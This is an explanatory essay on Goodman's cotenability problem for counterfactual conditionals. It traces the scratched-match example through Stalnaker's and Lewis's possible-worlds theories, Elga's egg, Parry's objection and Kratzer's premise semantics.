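# Goodman's match and the cotenability problem for counterfactual conditionals

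## Goodman's argument: why the match needs background facts, and why they cannot be specified without a circle

A counterfactual conditional is a sentence about what would have happened if something had been different. The standard example, from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998), is "If that match had been scratched, it would have lighted." The "if" part is the antecedent (A), the "would" part is the consequent (C), and philosophers write the whole as A □→ C. People use such sentences to discuss causes, what a fragile glass would do, and what would have come of a different choice. The cotenability problem concerns what makes these sentences true. Anyone who says that the match would have lighted relies on facts that the sentence leaves out, such as that the match was dry. Goodman found that he could not say which facts a speaker may rely on without using further counterfactuals.

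Counterfactuals contrast with indicative conditionals, which concern what is actually the case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Willow Starr and Alex Kocurek illustrate the contrast with a well-known pair of sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, as far as anyone knows, because Oswald acted alone. The name "counterfactual" is a little misleading, because the antecedent can be true. A doctor may say "If Jones had swallowed arsenic, he would have shown just these symptoms" as evidence that Jones did swallow arsenic. Goodman's puzzle concerns the more common case, in which the antecedent is false.

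The "if" of elementary logic, called the material conditional, does not help with that case, because it is true whenever its antecedent is false or its consequent is true. On that reading, every counterfactual with a false antecedent is true. Dohrn (2020), in *Counterfactual Conditionals*, retells Goodman's example of a piece of butter that never left the refrigerator. "If the butter had been heated to 150°, it would have melted" is true on this reading, and so is "If the butter had been heated to 150°, it would not have melted". Heating the butter cannot settle the matter, because the antecedent is then no longer false.

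Goodman (1947), in *The Problem of Counterfactual Conditionals*, looked instead for a connection between antecedent and consequent. The paper grew out of an abandoned 1944 manuscript. He gave it as a talk in May 1946, published it in *The Journal of Philosophy* in February 1947, and reprinted it in 1955 as the first chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. He observed that scratching a match does not logically imply a flame. A flame follows only when one adds that the match is well made and dry enough, that there is enough oxygen, and so on, and even then it follows by a law of nature, not by logic alone. Someone who says the match would have lighted if scratched is also claiming that these conditions held, not merely that it would have lighted *provided* it was dry.

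Goodman saw two problems. The first, which he called the problem of relevant conditions, was to say which true background statements (S) we may combine with the antecedent. The second was to say what makes a general statement a law.

Goodman also had to distinguish laws from generalisations that merely happen to be true. Suppose that every coin in his pocket on VE Day was silver. Together with "this penny was in his pocket on VE Day", this generalisation implies that the penny was silver. Yet nobody would accept that if the penny had been in his pocket, it would have been silver; the pocket would have held one coin that was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) gives a similar pair: "all pieces of copper conduct electricity" supports a counterfactual about the thing in my hand, while "all men in this room are third sons" supports none about a man who might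 have walked in. Goodman proposed that people treat a generalisation as a law when they are willing to predict from it before checking all its cases, whereas they would accept the statement about the pocket only after looking at every coin. This proposal leaves open which generalisations deserve such trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, he saw no obvious way to identify laws except by their support for counterfactuals, a characterisation that remains controversial and would introduce another circle.

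The problem of relevant conditions would remain even if Goodman had a complete list of the laws. Bennett (1984), in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, states Goodman's theory with a gap at the end: the counterfactual is true if and only if C is derivable by laws from A together with true propositions which ___. Goodman tried several ways to fill the gap.

### The criteria that fail

A *leads by law* to C when C follows logically from A together with the laws of nature. We cannot avoid choosing among the background facts by adding a complete description of the actual world to A, because that description includes not-A. The match was not scratched, and from "it was scratched" together with "it was not scratched" everything follows, including both that the match lit and that it did not. Requiring only that *some* set of truths yield the consequent when added to A doesn't help, because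 the set containing only not-A always will.

Admitting only truths that are logically consistent with A does not solve the problem, as Goodman shows with "If that radiator had frozen, it would have broken." Suppose the radiator never fell below 33° F. Logic alone does not rule out a radiator freezing at that temperature, so this fact is admitted. But no radiator ever freezes without falling below 33° F, so it is trivially true both that all radiators that do so break and that all radiators that do so stay whole. With the temperature added to the antecedent, it follows that the radiator both breaks and does not break. Goodman considered banning generalisations that have no instances, but found that one can get round the ban by adding things that do exist. "Everything that is either a soap bubble or a radiator that freezes without falling below 33° F breaks" has plenty of instances, all of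 them soap bubbles. Replacing soap bubbles with powder, which does not break, gives a generalisation that supports the opposite conclusion.

So the test has to include the laws of nature. Statements are *compatible* when they are jointly consistent with logic and those laws, and the revised test admits every truth that is compatible with A. This excludes the temperature reading, but the test still fails, because truths that are each compatible with A can together contradict it. Suppose Jones is in neither North Carolina nor South Carolina, and the antecedent is that he is in Carolina. "Jones is not in North Carolina", "Jones is not in South Carolina" and "North Carolina and South Carolina make up the whole of Carolina" are each compatible with that antecedent. Combined with it, they form a contradiction, from which everything again follows.

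Requiring only that there be some S jointly compatible with A avoids the contradiction but makes too many counterfactuals true. If S is "he is not in South Carolina", then if Jones were in Carolina, he would be in North Carolina. If S is "he is not in North Carolina", he would be in South Carolina. The two counterfactuals cannot both be true, and if nothing settles where he would have gone, neither is. Goodman therefore also required that no other set of truths S′ be compatible with A and lead from it to not-C.

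Even that is too crude, because not-C is itself a truth and can serve as the rival. "The match did not light" is compatible with scratching (people scratch damp matches to no effect), and it trivially leads to itself. The ban would then make almost every counterfactual false, the match sentence included. Goodman's answer was that the background must not decide the question by itself: S and S′ both have to be neutral between C and not-C. Chateaubriand (2011), in *Goodman and Parry on Counterfactuals*, works out that only one part of this new demand does any work, namely that the rival set be compatible with C. The other parts follow from what the rule already required. The full rule now makes A □→ C true if and only if

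- there is a set S of true statements, compatible with C and with not-C, such that A and S are compatible and together lead by law to C; and
- there is no set S′ of true statements, compatible with C and with not-C, such that A and S′ are compatible and together lead by law to not-C.

At this point the match, which had seemed the easy case, turns into the counterexample. The law behind the match sentence is that every match lights if it is well made, dry, supplied with oxygen and scratched. The same law has another form: every match that is well made, supplied with oxygen and scratched, and that does *not* light, is not dry. Now take as S that the match was well made, that there was oxygen, and that the match did not light. All of this is true, since nobody scratched it. It is compatible with scratching. It is also neutral about dryness, because an unlit match may be dry or damp. Yet together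 with the scratching it leads by law to "the match was not dry". The rule therefore gives "If the match had been scratched, it would not have been dry" the same kind of support as "it would have lighted", and only the sentence about lighting is one that a sensible speaker would accept. (W. T. Parry noticed in 1957 that a purely logical trick also defeats the rule.)

Djordjevic (2005), in *Counterfactuals*, points out that the same derivation works against each background condition, not just dryness. One can equally derive that if the match had been scratched, it would have been badly made, or that there would have been too little oxygen. He adds that the derivation is good reasoning in the indicative. Someone who finds a fresh, unburnt match may properly conclude that if it was scratched, then it was damp or defective or short of air. This conclusion relies on the observed fact that the match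 did not light. A speaker of the counterfactual has to set that fact aside, but the rule does not include this requirement.

### Cotenability and the circle

Goodman's diagnosis was that "the match did not light", though compatible with scratching, *would not have been true* if someone had scratched the match. He therefore required S to be *cotenable* with A, not just compatible with it. S is cotenable with A when the counterfactual "if A were true, S would be false" (A □→ not-S) is false.

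The cotenability condition gives the right verdict on the match only if we already know that the match would have lighted if scratched. To show that it would have lighted, we need to include its dryness among the relevant conditions. We may include dryness only if it is cotenable with the scratching, that is, only if "If it had been scratched, it would not have been dry" is false. But the argument that starts from "it did not light" supports that sentence, so to reject the sentence we must exclude this premise. We can exclude it only on the ground that it is not cotenable with the scratching, which means that the match would have lighted if scratched, and this is what we set out to show. With the match, the reasoning returns to the original counterfactual in two steps. In other cases, each counterfactual may depend on another without end, so Goodman spoke of an infinite regress or a circle.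 He wrote, "I do not at present see any way of meeting the difficulty."

The circle is a problem because the definition fits two incompatible verdicts about the match. We can grant that the match is well made and that there is enough oxygen, and admit any other fact only if it is true and cotenable with scratching. If the match would have lighted, then "it did not light" is not cotenable with scratching. The argument that the match would have been damp loses that premise, dryness remains cotenable, and it follows that the match would have lighted, as assumed. If instead the match would not have been dry, then dryness is not cotenable with scratching. The argument that the match would have lighted loses that premise, "it did not light" remains cotenable, and it follows that the match would have been damp, as assumed. The definition gives no reason to prefer the first verdict, which is the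 sensible one.

The strange verdict is even right in some settings. Djordjevic repeats an example from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in which Harry has a phobia about matches, and when he sees anyone scratch one, he puts it in water. With Harry in the room, it is reasonable to say "it would have been wet". The facts about Harry make the difference, but a definition that takes cotenability for granted cannot explain how.

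### Starting from counterfactuals that need no background

Goodman mentioned one way to avoid the circle but thought it unpromising. Some counterfactuals need no relevant conditions, because A alone leads by law to C. One could accept these first, use them to test which facts are cotenable with which antecedents, accept the counterfactuals that those facts support, and continue in this way without assuming what is to be proved.

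With Goodman's definition of cotenability, the plan fails at its first step. The only counterfactuals available then are those in which A alone leads by law to the consequent. A fact S therefore fails the test only if A alone leads by law to not-S, which means that S is incompatible with A. So the first step brings back mere compatibility. "The match did not light" and "the match was dry" both pass, so the match, if struck, would have lighted and would also have been damp. Repeating the test with these results excludes both facts, which leaves both counterfactuals unsupported. Repeating it again readmits both facts.

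The definition may be too weak, since it requires only that S would not have been false. A stricter definition requires that S *would still have been true*, so that S is cotenable with A if A □→ S. Chateaubriand illustrates the difference with two friends who both went to a party. "Even if I hadn't gone, you would still have gone" is a semifactual, a conditional with a false antecedent and a true consequent. Goodman took such a sentence to rule out only that you *would* have stayed away, and on that reading the two definitions coincide. Chateaubriand follows David Lewis in holding that it also rules out that you *might* have stayed away. On that reading, the stricter definition admits only facts that were sure to survive the change.

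Jonathan Bennett argued in 1974 that the strong definition is useless for Goodman's purposes; Chateaubriand sets out the reasoning. Let A □→ C be true because of some true S₁, such that A and S₁ together lead by law to C. By the strong definition, A □→ S₁ must also be true. If that conditional is true in the same way, there is a further truth S₂, such that A and S₂ lead by law to S₁, and A □→ S₂ is true as well. Either this goes on forever or it stops at some Sₙ to which A leads by law on its own. If it stops, then since A and Sₙ lead to the statement before Sₙ in the chain, A alone leads to that statement too. Repeating this step shows that A alone leads to S₁, and so to C, without any help from background facts. But no law guarantees that a scratched match is dry, or that it lights whatever its condition, so the match sentence would be false. The argument assumes that semifactuals need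 the same kind of support as other counterfactuals. A theorist can avoid it by explaining "would still have been true" in another way, as Lewis did with his ranking of possible worlds.

Bennett concluded that the weak definition is the proper one. It has a defect apart from the circle, and Jones in Carolina shows it. Suppose that nothing settles which state he would have been in, so that both counterfactuals about him are false. Since it is false that he would have been in South Carolina, "he is not in South Carolina" is cotenable with his being in Carolina. But that fact, with a little geography, leads to his being in North Carolina, so one of the two counterfactuals is true after all. John Pollock proved the general result in 1976, and Djordjevic reconstructs the proof:

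1. Let A be false, and let A □→ not-C be false as well.
2. Then A □→ (A and not-C) is also false, because "A and not-C" entails not-C.
3. "A and not-C" is the denial of the material conditional "if A then C". By the weak definition, therefore, that material conditional is cotenable with A.
4. The material conditional is true, since A is false, and together with A it yields C. So A □→ C is true.

If relevant conditions only have to be true and cotenable with A, then for any false A and any C, either C or not-C would have been the case had A been true, even when the facts don't settle which. Goodman held that both counterfactuals can be false. He could have secured this by keeping the ban on rival sets, but he never said whether he meant to. He also used S both for a set of statements and for their conjunction, which leaves it unclear whether each relevant condition has to be cotenable with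 A separately or all of them together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where this matters. Suppose a room is dark, and it stays dark only as long as nobody strikes the match. Each fact is cotenable with striking the match when tested alone, but together they rule it out. Djordjevic concludes that Goodman left no final truth conditions, having decided that such details were unimportant compared with the circle.

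By the weak definition, not-C is cotenable with A exactly when A □→ C is false. So A □→ C is true exactly when not-C is not cotenable with A, and each notion can be defined in terms of the other. Chateaubriand calls this equivalence trivial, but it means that no one can settle what cotenability is before turning to counterfactuals. Some critics have looked for the mistake earlier in Goodman's argument. Gleb (1977), in *Counterfactuals and cotenability*, agreed that the condition is viciously circular, but argued that the evidence for it raises two separate problems, that neither needs cotenability for its solution, and that one of them depends on the notion of explanation. Dohrn suggests that the trouble may begin with Goodman's decision to treat the consequent as something one derives from the antecedent and other premises.

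Speakers can indicate which facts they are holding fixed, sometimes through wording alone. In Goodman's example, most people would accept both that if New York City were in Georgia, it would be in the South, and that if Georgia included New York City, Georgia would not lie entirely in the South. The two antecedents describe the same arrangement, but people hold Georgia's borders fixed when they accept the first sentence and the city's location fixed when they accept the second. Context can have the same effect without a change of wording. In an example from W. V. Quine, a speaker may complete "If Caesar had been in charge during the Korean War" by saying that he would have used the atom bomb when the topic is his brutality, or catapults when it is his weapons. Most theorists now expect context to be part of any solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But in the match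 example, "it would have lighted" and "it would not have been dry" follow the same antecedent, and people accept the first and reject the second without any unusual context.

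## Stalnaker and Lewis: truth at the closest possible worlds

Goodman looked for facts to join with the antecedent. The theory that became standard after him instead uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. The counterfactual "If the match had been scratched, it would have lighted" is true if the match lights in a world where someone scratches it and everything else stays as close as possible to how it actually is. The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker published the first influential version of this theory in 1968, and David Lewis published his own in 1973.

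### From hypothetical belief to a possible world

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with how a person decides whether to believe a conditional. His example was a true-or-false item in an opinion survey: "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam conflict, the United States will use nuclear weapons." Being sure that China will stay out is no reason to tick "true", as it would be if the conditional were material. The respondent also doesn't need to see a connection between the two events, which Goodman had looked for. Someone who thinks domestic politics will lead the United States to use nuclear weapons whether or not China enters will still tick "true".

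Stalnaker took a procedure for evaluating conditionals from the British philosopher Frank Ramsey, in which you add the antecedent hypothetically to your beliefs and consider whether the consequent is then true. Ramsey had in mind people with no opinion about the antecedent. Someone who believes it false must also give up other beliefs to stay consistent, and can do this in more than one way. A person who imagines scratching the dry, unlit match can give up the belief that it did not light, or the belief that it was dry. Stalnaker refers to Goodman's problem of relevant conditions in a footnote to this discussion.

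Ramsey's test concerns belief, but the truth of a conditional should not in general depend on anyone's attitudes. Stalnaker therefore replaced the revised stock of beliefs with a possible world, which he called its "ontological analogue". Dohrn doubts that the test supports this step. Sensible people revise their beliefs as the evidence requires, and this need not be the smallest possible revision. And facts that nobody knows play no part in revising beliefs, though they help determine which world differs least from ours. Stalnaker's own example illustrates the second difference. A man wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. He is thinking of a world where the boss is in the same mood as in ours, but he may not know what that mood was. Stalnaker saw this as an advantage, because the man can ask the boss's secretary, and so evidence about the actual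 world bears on something that never happened.

To make the idea exact, Stalnaker introduced a selection function, f. It takes an antecedent A and a starting world w, and it returns a single world, f(A, w). A □→ C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(A, w). The function has to meet four conditions:

1. A is true at f(A, w).
2. f(A, w) is the "absurd world", where every statement is true, only if no world that is possible relative to w makes A true.
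3. If A is true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself.
4. If B is true at f(A, w), and A is true at f(B, w), then f(A, w) and f(B, w) are the same world.

Condition 3 holds because no world resembles w more than w does. Condition 4 keeps the choices consistent. If the function picked different worlds for A and B, and both statements were true in both worlds, each world would rank ahead of the other. Together, the conditions make the function behave as if it ranked worlds in a single order, with w first.

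The four conditions settle which arguments with conditionals are valid, but not whether the match would have lighted, since a function that selects a world with a flame and a function that selects a world with a damp match can both meet them. Stalnaker accepted this, and thought that logic and the complete non-conditional facts might together still leave the truth of a counterfactual open. He called the choice of function the "pragmatic problem" of counterfactuals, and he expected its solution to involve the context, the speaker's purpose and the beliefs of the community. Context plays a similar role in "All's well that ends well", where "all" keeps one meaning but the context determines which things it covers. Stalnaker also suggested that a theory of the kind Goodman wanted, about which predicates people may project from observed cases to new ones, might one day help to rank the worlds.

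### The soaked match

In Stalnaker's logic, adding a condition to the antecedent of a true counterfactual can produce a false one. It may be true that a match would light if someone struck it, and false that it would light if someone left it in water overnight and then struck it. This would be impossible if a counterfactual meant that its consequent follows from its antecedent and one fixed set of background facts, because whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds another. On Stalnaker's theory the two antecedents select different worlds, and the match is dry only in the first.

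Some theorists still defend a fixed background. They cite the linguist Irene Heim's observation that such pairs sound much worse in reverse order. After "If the match had been soaked and struck, it would not have lighted", it is odd to add "If it had been struck, it would have lighted." On their view, a counterfactual covers every antecedent-world within a range that the conversation sets, and mentioning soaking widens that range. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, these theorists must then explain which soaked-match worlds enter the range, and some answer that the most similar ones do.

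### Lewis's spheres and his definition of cotenability

Lewis (1973), in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility*, arranged the worlds in nested spheres around the actual world. Each sphere contains all the worlds that differ from the actual world by no more than a certain amount. A □→ C is true in either of two cases, and only then. Either some sphere contains an A-world (a world where A is true) and C is true at every A-world in that sphere, or there are no A-worlds, which makes the counterfactual trivially true. For the match, one widens the sphere until it includes a world where someone scratches the match, then checks whether the match lights in every such world in the sphere.

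Lewis avoided the simpler phrase "the closest A-worlds" because he thought there might not be any. In the version of his example reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, he imagines being over seven feet tall. For any world where he is over seven feet, a world where he exceeds seven feet by half as much is closer to his actual height. Hájek (2025) argues in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* that this example counts against Lewis's own rule. If closeness in height counts, then it is true that if Lewis had been over seven feet tall, he would have been under seven feet and one inch, under seven feet and half an inch, and so on for every smaller fraction of an inch. But he would also have exceeded seven feet by some definite amount, and these claims cannot all be true in the same world.

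Lewis also used the spheres to define cotenability in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. S is cotenable with A if and only if S is a necessary truth or S is true throughout some sphere that contains an A-world. The second condition means that some A-world is closer than any world where S is false. This definition let him keep Goodman's formula that A □→ C is true if and only if A, together with premises cotenable with A, logically implies C.

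- Let S be cotenable with A, and let A and S together imply C. Then S is true throughout some sphere that contains an A-world. Every A-world in that sphere is therefore a C-world, so A □→ C is true.
- Let A □→ C be true. Then some sphere contains an A-world, and all its A-worlds are C-worlds. The material conditional "if A then C" is true throughout that sphere, which makes it cotenable with A. Together with A, it implies C.

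Lewis avoids Goodman's circle by taking the ranking of worlds as given and defining cotenability from it. Laws of nature are usually cotenable with the antecedent too, since Lewis held that a world's closeness depends heavily on how well it conforms to the actual laws.

The second half of the proof uses only the material conditional as a premise, and does not mention dryness or oxygen. In *Similarity and cotenability* (2013), Djordjevic shows that dryness can fail Lewis's test. In his example, a man stands up to his knees in water, holding a dry, well-made match, and the nearest matchbox is miles away. Dipping the match would take a smaller departure from actuality than striking it. So some worlds where the match is wet are closer than any world where he strikes it, and every sphere wide enough to include a world where he strikes it also includes one where it is wet. "The match is dry" is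 therefore not cotenable with striking it, though dryness is part of why it would have lighted. Djordjevic concludes that Lewis's notion of cotenability explains nothing, and that no single scale of similarity can serve every antecedent.

The example defeats the definition but is less damaging to Lewis's truth condition. The worlds that cause the trouble, where the man dips the match without striking it, do not affect whether the match is dry in the closest worlds where he strikes it. A defender could drop the definition and admit dryness because it holds in those closest worlds. Djordjevic anticipates this reply and answers that Lewis's 1973 theory does not guarantee that the match is dry there. Whether it is dry depends on how worlds are ranked, and Lewis had so far described the ranking only as overall similarity.

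### One closest world or several

Stalnaker's function always selects one world, while Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for closest. Lewis's example was a pair of composers, the Frenchman Bizet and the Italian Verdi. Nothing seems to favour either the claim that they would both have been French if they had been compatriots or the claim that they would both have been Italian. If only one world is selected, one of these counterfactuals has to be true. On Lewis's rule both are false, though it is true that they would have been both French or both Italian. Goodman had also wanted to be able to reject both counterfactuals about which Carolina Jones would have been in.

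Ordinary speech supports Stalnaker's theory. People deny "If Kennedy were alive today, we wouldn't be in this Vietnam mess" by saying that if he were alive, we *would* be in it. They negate only the consequent, as though exactly one of the two sentences had to be true. Lewis answered that English speakers can also deny a "would" sentence with a "might" sentence, such as "If they had been compatriots, they might not have been French." He took this sentence to be true exactly when "If they had been compatriots, they would have been French" is false. If Lewis is right, Stalnaker's theory makes "would" and "might" mean the same whenever the antecedent is possible, although they plainly differ in meaning.

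In 1981 Stalnaker moved part of the way towards Lewis. On his revised theory, any of several tied worlds may be selected, and a counterfactual is true only if it is true on every such selection. "They would have been French" is then neither true nor false. Lewis counts such sentences as false and Stalnaker counts them as indeterminate, but neither counts them as true. Likewise, if a coin was never tossed, neither "it would have landed heads" nor "it would have landed tails" is true on either theory.

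### Three worlds for one match

Ties in closeness matter for Goodman's example. In the actual world, the match is dry and unlit, and nobody scratches it. Three worlds are candidates for the closest world where someone does.

| World | Changes apart from the scratching | Do the actual laws hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Scratched, dry and lit | The match lights | Yes |
| Scratched, wet and unlit | The match is wet | Yes |
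| Scratched, dry and unlit | None | No |

If closeness were only a count of changed facts, the dry, unlit world would be closest, and the match would not have lighted. Giving the laws priority rules out that world but leaves the other two tied at one change each. On Lewis's rule, it would then be false that the match would have lighted. A finer count does not obviously help, because a flame also brings heat and smoke, and a wet match needs water that came from somewhere. Goodman's question therefore becomes why a world with an extra flame is closer than a world with a wet match.

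The match was dry before the time of the supposed scratching, whereas its failure to light came after. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, observed that people who reason from a supposition about the present freely use what they know about the past, but not what they know about the future. However, they do not always hold the past fixed. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so one can argue that if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But one can also argue that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. The second argument relies on a backtracking counterfactual, one on which the past would have been different if something later had been different.

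Lewis held that counterfactuals are vague and that context resolves the vagueness in different ways. In Quine's example of Caesar in Korea, a speaker may give either answer, but not both at once. Context can likewise make such backtracking reasoning acceptable, though people soon return to a standard reading on which the past stays fixed.

One could build the standard reading into the theory by keeping the past as it was until shortly before the antecedent, making a smooth transition, and letting events follow the laws from then on. Lewis agreed that this gives the right results in a wide range of cases, including the match. He rejected it as a general account because it does not cover suppositions that aren't about a particular time, such as "if kangaroos had no tails", and because it rules out backward causation and time travel in advance. He wanted the fixed past to follow from a ranking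 of worlds that does not refer to the direction of time.

### Nixon's button and the ordered weights

An objection Kit Fine raised in 1975 made such a ranking urgent. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" seems true, or at least could be. But if no holocaust ever happens, a world where he presses the button and a small fault stops the missiles is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so judging by similarity seems to make the counterfactual false.

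Lewis replied that the similarity used to evaluate counterfactuals need not match people's first impressions of similarity. He assumed deterministic laws, under which two worlds that obey them are exactly alike either at all times or at none. He then compared four kinds of world where Nixon presses the button.

- A few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain shortly beforehand, in breach of the actual laws. Lewis called this a small miracle. The past matches ours perfectly until then, and the holocaust follows by law.
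- Nothing breaks the actual laws. In that case the whole past must differ from ours, however far back one goes.
- A small miracle leads Nixon to press the button, and another stops the signal. Life goes on much as in our world, but his fingerprint, his memory and the click on the tape remain.
- After the button, a vast miracle stops the signal and also removes every trace, so that the future matches ours perfectly. Fingerprints, memories, magnetic tape and escaping light each need a different violation of law.

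The counterfactual comes out true only if the world with a single small miracle is the closest. Lewis therefore ranked the considerations in this order:

1. Avoid big, widespread and diverse violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly.
3. Avoid even small, local and simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular fact.

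This list breaks the tie between the match worlds. The lit world needs only a small miracle in somebody's brain that leads to the scratching, and the flame follows by law. The match was dry until then, so the wet world needs either an earlier departure from our history, which gives somebody time to spill water on the match, or a further miracle that wets it. An earlier departure shortens the period in which the world is exactly like ours, and a further miracle adds a violation of law. The dry, unlit world needs a second miracle to stop the flame, and this gains only approximate similarity to our world, since the scratch and the memory of scratching remain.

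The list also handles Sellars's example of Harry, who puts a match in water whenever he sees it scratched. If Harry is in the room, the small miracle that leads to the scratching also leads, by the laws of nature, to a wet match.

### Elga's egg

Lewis's list of similarity criteria treats past and future alike. He attributed the difference between them to how histories diverge and merge in worlds like ours. He held that a small miracle is enough to make two histories diverge, but only a huge one can make them merge again, because events leave so many traces. Elga argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2001) that this claim is false.

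At 8:00 Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan, and by 8:05 it has cooked. If we run the laws backwards from 8:05, air waves and vibrations in the pan converge on the egg and throw it back into its shell. This takes extremely fine coordination among vast numbers of molecules, and almost any small change would disrupt it. If we move a few molecules in the pan at 8:05 and run the laws backwards again, the egg stays in the pan, growing colder and eventually rotten as we go further back.

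In this world, viewed forwards in time, a puddle of rotten slime in the pan slowly becomes fresh and warms up until, at 8:05, it looks like a just-cooked egg. Gretta never cracked it, though she remembers doing so and her neighbour's videotape shows it. Lewis had assumed that such traces would be absent until a miracle produced them, but in Elga's world they form lawfully, by processes that look like an incredible conspiracy. The world contains one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards. Lewis's list gives no reason to rank it below a world that matches ours until just before 8:00, when Gretta puts the egg back in the refrigerator. So the list fails to support the obvious claim that if she had not cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg afterwards.

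One reply is to treat the un-rotting egg as a big violation of law, because it goes against thermodynamics on a huge scale. But the fundamental laws of motion permit it. If thermodynamic regularities count as laws too, then the direction of time comes partly from thermodynamics, not from the size of miracles alone. A second reply is that a shared fact brings two worlds closer only if it has the same explanation in both. The cooked egg at 8:05 exists in both worlds, but in ours the explanation is that Gretta cracked it, and in Elga's world it is a long reversal of decay, so the match doesn't bring the worlds closer. This reply handles the egg, but it makes closeness depend on explanation as well as on laws and particular facts. A theorist can also return to holding the past fixed by stipulation and accept the limits that Lewis wanted to avoid.

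Elga's construction uses a small later miracle to remove an event that happened, and it is far from clear that such a miracle could add a past scratching that never happened, as Goodman's sentence requires. But the argument would apply to a match that was actually struck, since burning is as irreversible as cooking.

### Whether closeness explains the verdicts

Lewis held that we must use what we know about counterfactuals to discover the right similarity relation and its weights, "not the other way around". Critics take this as a sign that closeness merely reflects verdicts people reach in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two such complaints. G. Lee Bowie argued in 1979 that weights complex enough to give the right verdicts could have no independent, non-circular justification. Paul Horwich asked in 1987 why people should have evolved "such a baroque notion"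 of dependence.

Lewis's procedure avoids Goodman's circle because, although he used counterfactuals as evidence for the list, the list itself refers only to laws, particular facts, and regions of space and time. A rule fitted to one case can also explain others if it works there without adjustment. Lewis drew his list from the case of Nixon's button, and it gives the right verdict on the match both with and without Harry. Its failure with the egg is serious for the same reason, since the egg is an equally ordinary case and changing the list to accommodate it would again be fitting the list to the verdict.

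Stalnaker instead rejects the demand for an account of closeness that makes no use of counterfactuals. On his view, the theory can describe the structure of counterfactual thinking without reducing such thinking to something else. That position is consistent, and Elga's egg example does not count against it. But the structure allows one selection function that keeps the match dry and another that keeps it unlit, so it cannot explain why speakers who suppose that the match was scratched still assume it was dry but give up the fact that it did not light.

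## Theories that select the background facts directly: premises, independence and causal models

Other theorists kept Goodman's original plan of picking out the usable facts and deriving the consequent from them. The logician W. T. Parry returned to this plan in 1957 with an objection to Goodman's rule that was separate from the problem of the damp match.

### Parry's trick and the attempts to block it

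The statement "the match was not both scratched and unlit" is true simply because nobody scratched the match. It is also compatible with the match being scratched, and together they entail that the match lit. In the same way, for any false A and any C compatible with A, "not both A and not-C" can serve as a relevant condition. "Not both A and C" can often serve as the rival condition, which yields not-C.

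Chateaubriand worked out that, once such statements count, Goodman's rule makes A □→ C true exactly when A and C are compatible and at least one of them leads by law to the other. The match sentence is then false, since a scratch alone does not guarantee a flame, and a flame does not guarantee a scratch (one can light a match from a candle). The rule also makes some sentences true that should not be. Being in North Carolina means being in Carolina, so the rule implies that if Jones were in Carolina, he would be in North Carolina. It equally implies that he would be in South Carolina. Goodman had banned rival sets to avoid this result.

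Goodman replied in the same year by excluding any statement that follows by law from not-A. This excludes Parry's statement, but Chateaubriand shows that adding an irrelevant truth to it avoids the restriction. "The match was not both scratched and unlit, and Socrates died in 399 B.C." does not follow from the fact that nobody scratched the match. Yet it is true, compatible with scratching and, together with scratching, implies that the match lights, so all the earlier verdicts still follow.

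Parry based his own remedy on what people do when they suppose that Jones is in Carolina. They set aside his actual location and leave other things as they are, so the relevant conditions should include nothing about where he really is. Goodman objected that this covers only suppositions about location, and that "about" is too vague. He also gave a counterexample to Parry's formal version, in which Jones is in South Dakota. Jones is then in a state north of South Carolina, which would put him in North Carolina if he were in Carolina, but he is also in a state whose name contains "South", which would put him in South Carolina.

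Chateaubriand thinks Parry's informal idea survives this. In his view, all these premises are unsuitable because their truth depends on the antecedent's being false, so he proposes that relevant conditions must be *independent* of not-A. The counterfactual is true if A and some truth independent in this sense together lead by law to C. The match's dryness normally passes this test, but its being unlit does not, since it stayed unlit because it wasn't scratched.

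S can fail to be independent even if it would have been true either way. In Chateaubriand's example, a man takes a deadly poison at noon, and at one o'clock, when nothing can save him, Smith shoots him dead. He would have died early that afternoon with or without the shot. But his death was not independent of the shot, because the shot killed him. It would have been independent if the poison had already killed him by one o'clock.

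This condition gives the right result for the match, but Chateaubriand admits that attempts to define independence through counterfactuals face much the same problems as Goodman's attempts to define counterfactuals. He relies instead on our intuitive grasp of independence, which he considers at least as clear as our grasp of what follows by law.

### Kratzer's premise semantics

The linguist Angelika Kratzer allowed background facts that cannot all be true together with the antecedent. In *Partition and Revision* (1981), she considered every way of "adding as many facts to the antecedent as consistency permits" and required the consequent to follow from each resulting set.

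The exact version starts with a set of true premises. A subset is *A-consistent* if A could be true together with everything in it. It is *maximal* if adding any other premise from the set would make it inconsistent with A. Leaving aside complications with infinitely many worlds, A □→ C is true if and only if each maximal A-consistent subset, together with A, implies C.

For the match, grant that it is well made and has enough oxygen, and take four premises: "dry", "unlit", "unscratched", and the law that such a match lights if it is dry and scratched. Supposing that someone scratched it removes "unscratched". The other three cannot all stay, which leaves three maximal subsets:

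- "Dry" and the law, which imply that the match lit.
- "Unlit" and the law, which imply that it was not dry.
- "Dry" and "unlit", which imply that the law failed.

Neither "it would have lighted" nor "it would not have been dry" follows from each of the three subsets, so neither is true. Giving the law priority removes the last subset, but the other two still lead to conflicting conclusions.

If two of the premises are combined into one, "the match was unlit and unscratched", scratching contradicts the combined premise, so all of it goes, including the part about being unlit. "Dry" and the law remain, and they imply that the match would have lighted. Only the division of the facts into premises has changed. If "dry" is combined with "unscratched" instead, "unlit" and the law remain, and they imply that the match would have been damp.

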